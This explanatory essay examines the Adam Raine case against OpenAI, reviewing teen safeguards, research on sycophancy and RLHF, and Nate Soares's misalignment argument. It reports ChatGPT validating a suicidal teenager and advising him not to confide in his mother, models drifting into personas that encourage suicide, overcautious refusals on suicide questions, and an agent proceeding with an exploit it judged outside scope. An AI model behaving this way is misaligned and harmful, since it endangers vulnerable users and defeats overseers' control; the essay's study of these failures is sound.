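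One way to judge between the two is to ask what protects a teenager whose parents do nothing. In September 2025, such a teenager had very little protection beyond the model's ordinary safeguards, because the extra filter came only with a linked account. OpenAI has since extended the filter to every account it believes is a minor's, which supports the reply that the tools complement the design, at least for content. But the alerts, the protection that mattered most in Adam's case, still work only if parents have already linked their account. When Engadget asked what OpenAI would do if an unlinked account sent dangerous messages about eating disorders, the company did not say.

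In Common Sense Media's tests, the share of the chatbot's replies to serious mental-health messages that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% after the teen version launched, while the share that named a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows crisis lines appearing more often for minors. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen version may not explain the differences.

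Sending some teenagers to their parents can be dangerous, as a practitioner told Cha and colleagues. Common Sense Media's testers played, among other characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, for whom an alert sent home could have made things worse. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time and has no equivalent of Trusted Contact for minors, so a child in that position cannot name a school counsellor instead.

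### Privacy and the adult who is wrongly restricted

Alerts, like full parental access to chats, could also discourage teenagers from confiding. OpenAI tries to limit this by keeping conversations from parents and sharing only what it thinks they need to keep the child safe. As a result, parents complain that the alerts tell them too little to act on.

To predict age, OpenAI analyses the habits and conversation topics of adults as well as minors. Where age verification is available, users who object can avoid this analysis by giving Persona a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. That protects users better than storing the documents permanently would, though they have to trust both companies.

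Records of the conversations are the more sensitive data, and they can be put up for sale. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, without asking the users again, according to the blogger Markus Brinsa (*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*). The ban on minors' chats did not delete their earlier conversations.

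An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor keeps their account but loses some content and features until they verify their age through Persona. When age prediction reached users around the world, some adults complained that proving their age invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. For most people, taking a selfie is a minor inconvenience, but verification is harder for someone without identity papers or a camera, and more intrusive for an adult who confides in ChatGPT because they want to stay anonymous. The system might also misclassify adults studying for school exams more often than others, since schoolwork is one of the topics that suggest a user is a teenager.

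Wrongly restricting an adult usually causes mild, reversible harm, but the harm from failing to identify a minor may be severe and irreversible. This favours a low threshold for restricting accounts, as long as everyone can appeal quickly. At present, not everyone can. OpenAI acknowledges that verification is not available to every account, and that a fault in its mobile apps has shown the option to people who can't use it.

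## The claim that the model was too agreeable

Age checks and parental alerts do not explain why ChatGPT answered Adam Raine as it did. His parents partly blame sycophancy. If they are right, the fault lay in a tendency the model acquired in training, which could have affected a user of any age.

### What counts as sycophancy

A model can be too agreeable by giving up a correct answer because the user doubts it, praising a dull poem, or validating a feeling or plan, for instance by telling someone they are right to cut off their family. Researchers can check whether an abandoned answer was correct, but excessive validation is harder to judge because kind people validate feelings too. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a test for social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept.

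These habits don't always go together. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that three varieties of sycophancy were hard to tell apart from the text alone but involved clearly different activity inside the model. A company that corrects one of these habits in its chatbot may therefore not correct the others.

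The word "sycophancy" can also mislead. In ordinary use it means flattery for gain, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumes a human motive. Researchers use the word for a pattern in a model's replies, whatever produced it.

The important distinction with a suicidal user is between the feeling and the conclusion the person draws from it. A counsellor might say that the pain sounds unbearable, but would not agree that death makes sense.

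### How ratings can teach a model to agree

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that a model trained on people's judgements might learn to please them with flawed answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They studied five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

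"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five AI assistants on four tasks. The user asked for comments on a text and mentioned whether they liked it, challenged a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", suggested wrong answers to factual questions, or asked for an analysis of a famous poem while crediting it to the wrong poet. All five assistants shifted their answers toward the user's views. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and a wrong suggestion cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

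Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

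A preference that small can still have a large effect. Suppose a user writes that all his friends have turned against him. One possible reply says he is right to drop them, and another suggests asking one of them what happened. Raters pick the validating reply 55 times in 100. Under the usual formula for learning scores from comparisons, the reward model then has to score it higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

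Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next in an idealised version of human feedback training. If the model gave the validating reply with probability *p₀* before training, its probability *p* afterwards satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times e^{0.2\beta}$$

where *β* measures how hard the developers push the model toward high scores. The result depends on that pressure and on where the model started:

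| Pressure (*β*) | Validating replies, starting from 50% | Validating replies, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The raters were almost evenly split, with a slight preference for the validating reply, but under strong optimization pressure the model validates nearly every time, which none of them asked for. If they had slightly preferred the other reply, the same pressure would have made the model less sycophantic.

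Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model produce several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more honest overall but less honest on a large minority of questions.

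Their paper also offers a conjecture, so far untested, that the lean toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people with a mistaken belief tend to like answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate replies to their own messages. A reply that comforted a boy in Adam's state might have alarmed a hired rater.

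### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described how user ratings affected a model after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and also made changes involving memory and more recent data.

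Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total score, the flattering reply scores 0.12 lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

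OpenAI put the new version through four kinds of check before release:

- Its automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
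- A small number of users tried it, and they seemed to like it.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had skewed the training. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, despite its experts' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the *New York Times* reported a stronger objection from the tone team.

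The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The blogger Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller post that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025). In that post, OpenAI described the combination of changes, the missing test and the decision to overrule the experts, and acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". That admission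 may matter more in court than the rest, because it suggests that the company knew of the tendency before the update.

The update cannot explain the deaths in the lawsuits. Adam died before its release, and the other four deaths in the original group of ChatGPT cases came after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI apparently returned users to the late-March version, which Sam Altman said was also too sycophantic. If sycophancy contributed to these deaths, it must have been a more general tendency of GPT-4o.

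GPT-4o stayed in use for most of another year. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days, after users who had grown attached to it protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What agreeable replies do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models thousands of messages and counted how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 48% more often than people did on general requests for advice. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone had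 hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed harmful conduct in 47% of the statements describing it, some of which involved self-harm.

The researchers then asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with either an agreeable model or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also thought its answers were better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a model agreeable, whether or not they set out to hold people's attention.

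In two other experiments, 1,605 people read replies about imagined conflicts. Agreeable replies had similar effects whether their tone was warm or machinelike, and whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written them. This is a reason to doubt that laws such as California's, which requires chatbots to remind minors that they are not human, will help.

The participants were adults, 38 years old on average, discussing ordinary quarrels, and the researchers measured their intentions, not their later behavior. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on suicidal teenagers. But the direction of the effect resembles what the families allege. After one short conversation, people were surer of their own view and less inclined to repair the relationship with the other person.

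More recent models still score high on social sycophancy. Klem and Peters gave four chatbots 1,000 of the Reddit posts and checked the replies for three things: validating the poster, softening criticism and accepting the poster's version of events. They also presented 1,000 other quarrels from each side in turn, to see whether a chatbot would clear both parties. They ran everything through the public apps and also through the programming interfaces that developers use. These are the shares of sycophantic results on all four measures together:

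| Model | Public app | Developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

All four companies have since released newer models. The gap between the columns matters because researchers nearly always test through the developers' interface, while people in distress use the app. For three of the four models, testing through the developers' interface would make the chatbot look less sycophantic than it is in the app.

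The scores probably overstate the problem, because softened criticism can be ordinary politeness and validation can be proper empathy, as Klem and Peters acknowledge. *FIGS* (2026) introduced a test intended to avoid penalising empathy. OpenAI also appears to have reduced open flattery. In an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters describe, a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations on risky subjects. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 for praise and sycophancy, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. The habit of accepting the user's version of events may be harder to remove, because users are less likely to notice it and complain.

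### Whether ratings are the main cause

The explanation that human feedback made models too agreeable has met serious objections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy. On average, the models were already as sycophantic as the finished versions after training on example conversations, before any training on human preferences. On the test of social sycophancy, for example, OLMo 3's score rose from 53% to 84% with the example conversations and then to 88% with preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

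Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. Yang and colleagues found that even models trained only to predict text often gave in, so the two teams disagree about the earliest stage of training. But both found the habit in models that had not yet been trained on anyone's preferences.

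Human preferences may also favor inappropriate agreement less than researchers assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports on three collections of human choices between replies. In two of them, the preferred reply was only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, and in the third there was almost no difference. The effect in the worked example requires only a slight preference for such replies, but it would not occur without one. The same study suggests that models may also learn to agree too readily because many users are right. Raters then have good reason to prefer replies that agree, and the model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

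None of these models is GPT-4o, and their developers trained them on collected comparisons, not on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their own conversations. OpenAI's account therefore remains the best evidence on the April update. But it does little to explain why GPT-4o was agreeable in the preceding months, when Adam was using it. The example conversations or the company's written instructions could have been responsible. Instructions can have a large effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model validated the user in 50% of its replies when told to be objective and in 94% when told to be sycophantic.

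The cause of the model's agreeableness affects who is to blame. If users' ratings taught the model to agree, OpenAI can say it gave people what they liked. Yang and colleagues argue that their results place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the example conversations.

### Adam Raine's conversations

Much of what the Raines quote from their son's chats fits the claim that the model was too agreeable. ChatGPT told Adam that his pain was valid. When he wrote that it was the only one who knew he had already tried to end his life, it thanked him for his trust. It also praised the way he imagined his death. Each of these replies accepted his view of his situation, which a good friend would have challenged.

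At least one exchange does not fit the claim that the model was too agreeable. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his mother would see it. ChatGPT urged him not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". A model that simply agreed with its user would have encouraged him, and his mother might then have learned of the danger. On another occasion he said he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, which could also have brought help, and ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise to avoid opening up" to her about it.

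People who favor the diagnosis can reply that the model was agreeing with the whole conversation, in which months of messages outweighed a single one. Adam had told ChatGPT that it was his only confidant. Shapira and colleagues' definition allows for this explanation, since a user's position can build up over many messages. It is plausible because a long conversation strongly influences the next reply. But it is hard to test, because someone who has written thousands of messages has probably said something that almost any reply would agree with.

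Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, explain the exchange differently. The three University of Bergen scholars read excerpts from several long chatbot conversations as a critic would read a story. They argue that a chatbot not only affirms users but also draws them into a familiar plot and plays a part in it. With Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, ChatGPT played the brilliant assistant to a lone inventor. With Adam, they suggest, it played the one loyal friend of a misunderstood young man, in a relationship that also resembled grooming. The only friend in such a story has no reason to send the young man to his mother, so urging secrecy follows from the role.

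Unlike simple agreement, this reading accounts for both the validation and the secrecy. It also fits the case of Zane Shamblin, in which ChatGPT told him that he did not have to answer his parents' messages. But the researchers acknowledge that they relied on excerpts chosen by the families' lawyers. They also assume that chatbots learned to use such plots because companies train them to maximise engagement, which a close reading of transcripts cannot establish.

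A more mundane possibility is that a safeguard misfired. Adam wanted his mother to see part of his preparations. A model trained to discourage steps toward suicide might have objected for that reason and missed that he was asking for help. Its offer to be the place where he was seen could then have been a clumsy attempt to follow OpenAI's instruction to give users a space to feel heard. A misfiring safeguard would not explain why ChatGPT also advised him against confiding in his mother.

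OpenAI could test these explanations if it still has the model and the full conversation. It could rerun the chat up to Adam's message several hundred times and count how often the model urged secrecy. It could repeat the test without the months of earlier messages. If the advice disappeared, the long conversation must have produced it, through either accumulated agreement or a role the chatbot had taken on. In a third test, Adam's message could be changed to propose leaving his mother a letter asking for help. If the model objected to the letter just as often, a misfiring safeguard could not explain the advice.

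## The claim that the model's training failed to give it the right values

OpenAI could test why ChatGPT advised Adam Raine against confiding in his mother. Because a leading company released a model that could give such advice, some researchers conclude more broadly that nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably have the values its makers intend. Such a model would put the right things first when its aims conflict.

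The best-known advocate of this view is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligence, AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. In September 2025 Soares cited Adam's case as a warning about building such systems, according to Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025).

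### What misalignment means

Soares's diagnosis is misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency toward behavior that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A claim of misalignment is therefore incomplete without a statement of whose intentions the model went against.

Almost any bad result is unintended, so the word "misaligned" is useful only if it excludes some failures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), counts unintended behavior as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, which excludes incompetence. An AI system that trades shares for its designers may lose money because it misjudges which way a price will move, but it was still trying to do what they wanted. A system that made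 its profits through a fraud nobody had asked for would be misaligned.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, adds a condition about knowledge. It classifies a harm as misuse if a user deliberately uses the system to cause it against the developer's intent, as misalignment if the system knowingly causes it against that intent, and as a mistake if the system causes it unknowingly. The paper notes that a single incident can belong to several of these groups.

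A coding error in ordinary software is different, because a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that when a chatbot threatened a reporter a few years ago, its makers could not look for a setting called "threaten reporters" and switch it off. Training had set an enormous quantity of numbers, and no person had chosen any of them.

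Each diagnosis gives a different explanation of ChatGPT's advice to Adam about his mother:

| Diagnosis | What goes wrong | Possible explanation of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The program does not do what the programmer wrote | A fault gave the model the wrong instructions or only part of the conversation |
| Misuse | A user deliberately turns the system to a harmful end | Adam manoeuvred ChatGPT into advice it would normally not give |
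| Bad specification | The model does what its developers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing | OpenAI's instructions or ratings favored keeping the user's trust |
| Incompetence | The model aims at the right result but lacks the skill or information to reach it | ChatGPT misjudged how his mother would respond |
| Misalignment | Training instils a tendency the developers did not intend | ChatGPT had learned to remain his confidant, although OpenAI had tried to teach it to put his safety first |

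Researchers disagree most about where bad specification ends and misalignment begins. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats a badly chosen training target as one way alignment fails. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Soares's argument is mainly about this second failure.

### Soares's argument

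Soares and Yudkowsky's fullest discussion of harmful chatbots is If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to their book written in August 2025. It is mostly about delusions, but Soares applies the same reasoning to suicide. In Adam's case it has four steps:

1. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage a suicidal teenager to keep his thoughts secret.
2. ChatGPT could tell that such replies were harmful.
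3. Training had therefore produced something other than what OpenAI intended.
4. The same gap would be catastrophic in a far more capable system.

To support the first step, they point out that ChatGPT's flattery embarrassed OpenAI, which tried to stop it. On 25 April 2025, ChatGPT's hidden instructions told it to "match the user's vibe". Three days later, the instructions told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". But reports of chatbots feeding people's delusions continued for months.

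The second step rests on the answers models give to direct questions. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that models all answer that a person showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep and should not be told they are the chosen one. In actual conversations, some models do tell such a person they are the chosen one. He told Mounk that a model shown a conversation like Adam's will also answer that the chatbot's reply was wrong.

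Soares and Yudkowsky also cite the case of Allan Brooks, whose delusion ChatGPT had encouraged. A different chatbot quickly identified ChatGPT's claims as baseless when it first encountered them. But when *New York Times* journalists tested that chatbot, they found that it could be drawn into the same kind of conversation.

Soares told Mounk that he was arguing only for "weird desires for strange proxies". He does not claim that ChatGPT wanted Adam to die. A proxy is something that accompanies the real target during training but separates from it later. His usual example is human appetite. Evolution favored people who ate well, and a taste for sugar, salt and fat led people to do so until they invented ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards helpful replies may give a model a desire for something that usually goes with helpfulness, such as the user's approval.

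The argument also does not depend on ChatGPT having caused Adam's death. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the verge of psychosis is harmful but does it anyway. They say nobody should give John great power, even if some of his friends would have become ill without him. OpenAI's claim that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years earlier therefore does not rebut Soares's argument, which is based on what ChatGPT wrote.

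### Whether OpenAI got what it designed

The Raines' allegation of deliberate design seems to contradict the first step. In their complaint, quoted in NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, they say OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed".

Both accounts can be true if OpenAI chose the training signal but not everything that followed from it. If a sales manager deliberately pays staff only for signed contracts, some of them may start misleading elderly customers. The manager did not ask for that and may be appalled, but it is still a result of the pay scheme. His share of the blame depends on how foreseeable the result was and on what he did once complaints arrived. The Raines emphasise OpenAI's choice of training signal, while Soares emphasises the gap between that signal and the model's resulting behaviour.

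The two accounts can also both be true because a model can do what its developer intends without doing what its user intends. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an AI system as misaligned when it serves its developer at the user's expense, for example by manipulating the user. By that standard, a chatbot that held a boy's attention at his expense would be misaligned with him even if it worked as the company wished.

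Großmann warns that anyone can call a harmful outcome "unintended" after the event. An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that someone would have approved of, and the outcome nearly always contradicts at least one of these. He compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where a court should judge an action by what was knowable at the time. He recommends judging a model against a target set in advance.

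OpenAI had set such a target, at least on paper, because its Model Spec already forbade encouraging or enabling self-harm when Adam began using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT gave him practical information about suicide, as his parents allege, it violated that target, and Großmann's objection does not apply. But the Model Spec also told the model not to quit conversations with people in distress, so ChatGPT was arguably following OpenAI's instructions when it kept Adam talking for months. The model could therefore have broken a good rule and followed a bad one in the same set of chats.

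Mounk made a related objection in the interview. The model was trained both to please users and to obey safety rules, and with Adam the two aims conflicted. Mounk compared the model to a welfare official who wants to help the person at the desk but has to apply the regulations. Such an official may make bad decisions without having hidden desires, and Mounk saw no need to suppose ChatGPT had any.

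Soares replied that an official who told a suicidal teenager to keep quiet could not excuse it as an attempt to please. He also argued that raters often give extreme flattery a thumbs-down, so the model had gone further than they wanted. He compared this to people's taste for ice cream, which is sweeter and fattier than the foods they evolved to eat.

But training can overshoot in this way without creating any separate desire. Suppose raters like a little flattery and dislike a lot, so that their approval of a reply with an amount *x* of flattery, from 0 to 1, is

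$$U(x) = x - x^2$$

Approval rises until *x* is 0.5 and falls back to zero at 1. If nearly all the replies the raters compared had an *x* below 0.2, the reward model was trained almost entirely on the rising part of the curve. It may then give higher scores to more flattery at every level, and training on those scores can push the chatbot toward 1, where raters like its replies no more than plain ones. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment that found this pattern. As researchers trained harder on a learned score, the true quality of the answers first improved and then declined.

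Soares conceded much of this on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said the training data was ambiguous because perhaps none of the people giving thumbs-up ratings were at risk of psychosis. Their ratings were consistent with both "help the user" and "flatter the user", and the model may have learned flattery because it was easier. By this account, the company trained the model on a faulty signal, and the model also learned something its makers did not intend. The overshoot therefore does not show whether Mounk's or Soares's description is better.

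### Records and comparisons that could separate the explanations

OpenAI's training records would help most. Its engineers could take the reply in which ChatGPT advised Adam not to confide in his mother, write an alternative urging him to talk to her, and have the reward models used to train GPT-4o score both. If the actual reply scored higher, the training signal favored such advice and the fault lay in OpenAI's choice of signal. If the alternative scored higher, the model had departed from its training signal, the kind of failure Soares has in mind. The test would be less reliable if it included the whole conversation, since raters probably never judged one that long.

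The tests OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4o would show what it knew. If the model validated a simulated user's despair in a test in early 2024, that would undermine the claim that the company did not want such behavior, because it released the model anyway. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o's handling of self-harm only with single questions, as the Raines allege, it probably did not see the behavior in advance. That would support Soares's first step but would not help OpenAI against a charge of negligence, since a careful company might have looked for the behavior.

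A third approach is to compare models from developers with different incentives. If a non-profit's model fails as ChatGPT does, the profit motive is a less likely explanation than training methods shared across the industry. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested OLMo-2-32b, a fully open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Forty-three volunteer therapists and trainees assessed its replies in multi-turn conversations. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to continue talking.

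Clinicians regard such withdrawal as a failure too, but the Raines allege the opposite failure. Yet Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3, a later model from the same non-profit, was highly sycophantic. Excessive agreement thus appears even without a commercial motive, while ChatGPT's persistence may come more from OpenAI's own instructions. This conclusion is tentative because Judd tested only one model and suspects that others may withdraw in the same way.

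Commercial chatbots also differ from one another. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND comparison in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions about suicide that carried a very high or very low risk, but varied on the questions in between. Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. Both were overcautious replies to single questions. ChatGPT could apparently be too guarded when a stranger first asked it a question, yet become too accommodating after months of conversation with the same person.

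### Whether the model knew

A model that condemns a reply when asked about it can judge such replies when somebody raises the issue. The question "Should you say this to a suicidal teenager?" already contains the two facts that matter, that the teenager is suicidal and that the reply may be wrong. A medical student can describe a disease correctly in an exam and still fail to recognise it in a patient who complains of tiredness. The second step depends on whether ChatGPT was like the student or like John, who knows what he is doing.

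Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They gave eight models posts in which people had written about suicide or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model Adam used. Each post went to each model in four ways:

- on its own;
- with a label identifying its suicidal or self-harm content;
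- with a response protocol written with clinicians;
- with both the label and the protocol.

Another language model checked each reply for 29 possible faults and was not told which version had produced it. When the models received only the Reddit posts, between 17.8% and 63.9% of their replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common problem was inattention to what the person had written.

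The label made the models engage more, but it did not reliably reduce the faults and sometimes increased them. If they had merely failed to notice the danger, the label should have made their replies safer. The protocol consistently reduced both the faults and the refusals to engage.

This partly supports Soares, because it shows that a model can have the relevant fact and still respond badly. But the protocol worked without retraining, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive toward some other goal. The models seem more likely to have lacked a good default way of responding, as an untrained volunteer on a crisis line might. The experiment used single posts, though, and instructions might lose their effect over months of conversation. Soares says that OpenAI's instruction to stop flattering users largely failed.

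Goel and colleagues also examined the internal activity of some of the models. Earlier research had found a pattern that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The same pattern helped predict when models would refuse to engage with suicidal people, which suggests that they were partly treating a cry for help as a harmful request. When the researchers suppressed the pattern in two models, refusals fell, but in several cases the replies became riskier. A model that mistakes a cry for help for a harmful request does not know better in the sense that Soares means.

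*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives Soares's second step more support. The researchers had three open models, made by Google, Alibaba and Meta, play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, so the researchers could place any reply on a scale from assistant to something else.

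They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant's end of the scale in conversations about coding or writing. They moved well away from it when simulated users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts.

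Lu and colleagues then kept the model's internal activity within its normal range on this scale, which prevented the harmful outcome in the same conversation. In separate tests, where prompts told the models to adopt harmful characters, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. The same network could therefore have given the safer reply all along, and the method changed which character it was playing. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant character.

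That finding weakens the comparison with John. John has one character, so the contrast between his words and his conduct reveals something about him. A model that condemns a reply in one conversation and writes it in another may be more like an actor who has changed parts. This is not reassuring, since the company sells the model as an assistant, but it points to a failure to keep the model in one role rather than a settled preference for something harmful.

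A later case provides much clearer evidence of knowledge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Großmann, one agent wrote before going ahead that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it, so they should continue. Nobody has produced anything comparable from Adam's chats, and GPT-4o did not normally write out its reasoning before replying.

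Under Google DeepMind's definition, ChatGPT's replies to Adam would be misalignment only if the model knew they were harmful, and otherwise a mistake. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the model to know this, so the replies would be misaligned if they came from a faulty objective, such as winning the user's approval.

### From bad advice to a dangerous goal

The fourth step must connect a chatbot's bad judgement in conversation to an AI system that pursues a goal against people's wishes. Pursuing a goal means choosing actions over time and finding ways around obstacles. A chatbot can write one unwise reply after another without doing that. Soares and Yudkowsky accept this about present chatbots. They say that ChatGPT is not strategic about causing psychosis and has not, for instance, persuaded a deluded hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

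They argue that the connection lies in how companies make the models. Training instills proxies for the intended goals, and a more capable system has more ways to satisfy a proxy at the expense of the real goal. Soares adds that good behavior so far is weak evidence of good values. Early humans would have reproduced successfully whether they cared about passing on their genes or only about things that usually led to it. The two motives led to different behavior only after people invented contraception. Soares considers bizarre failures such as those in Adam's chats informative because they are the rare cases in which a model with the right values would behave differently from one that had learned only proxies.

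How much the failures show depends on how likely they would be if Soares were wrong. Let *W* be the theory that present training gives models unintended drives, *N* the theory that ordinary improvements will give them the intended values, and *E* the harmful replies. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

Suppose someone initially thinks the two theories are equally likely, and believes that *W* would produce such replies 90% of the time. If they think an ordinary, hurried company with immature methods would also produce them 60% of the time, the replies raise their belief in *W* only from 50% to 60%. If they think such a company would produce them only 10% of the time, their belief rises to 90%. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how often such a company would produce these replies. Those who have watched many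 software products fail tend to give a high estimate, while Soares, who stresses how hard OpenAI tried to stop the flattery, gives a low one.

One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejected the idea that a model has goals of its own, writing that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model". On this view, ChatGPT's eagerness to please is a human commercial value, and a more capable chatbot would serve that value more effectively without acquiring new ones. Such a chatbot would still be dangerous, but the remedy would be to change what companies reward.

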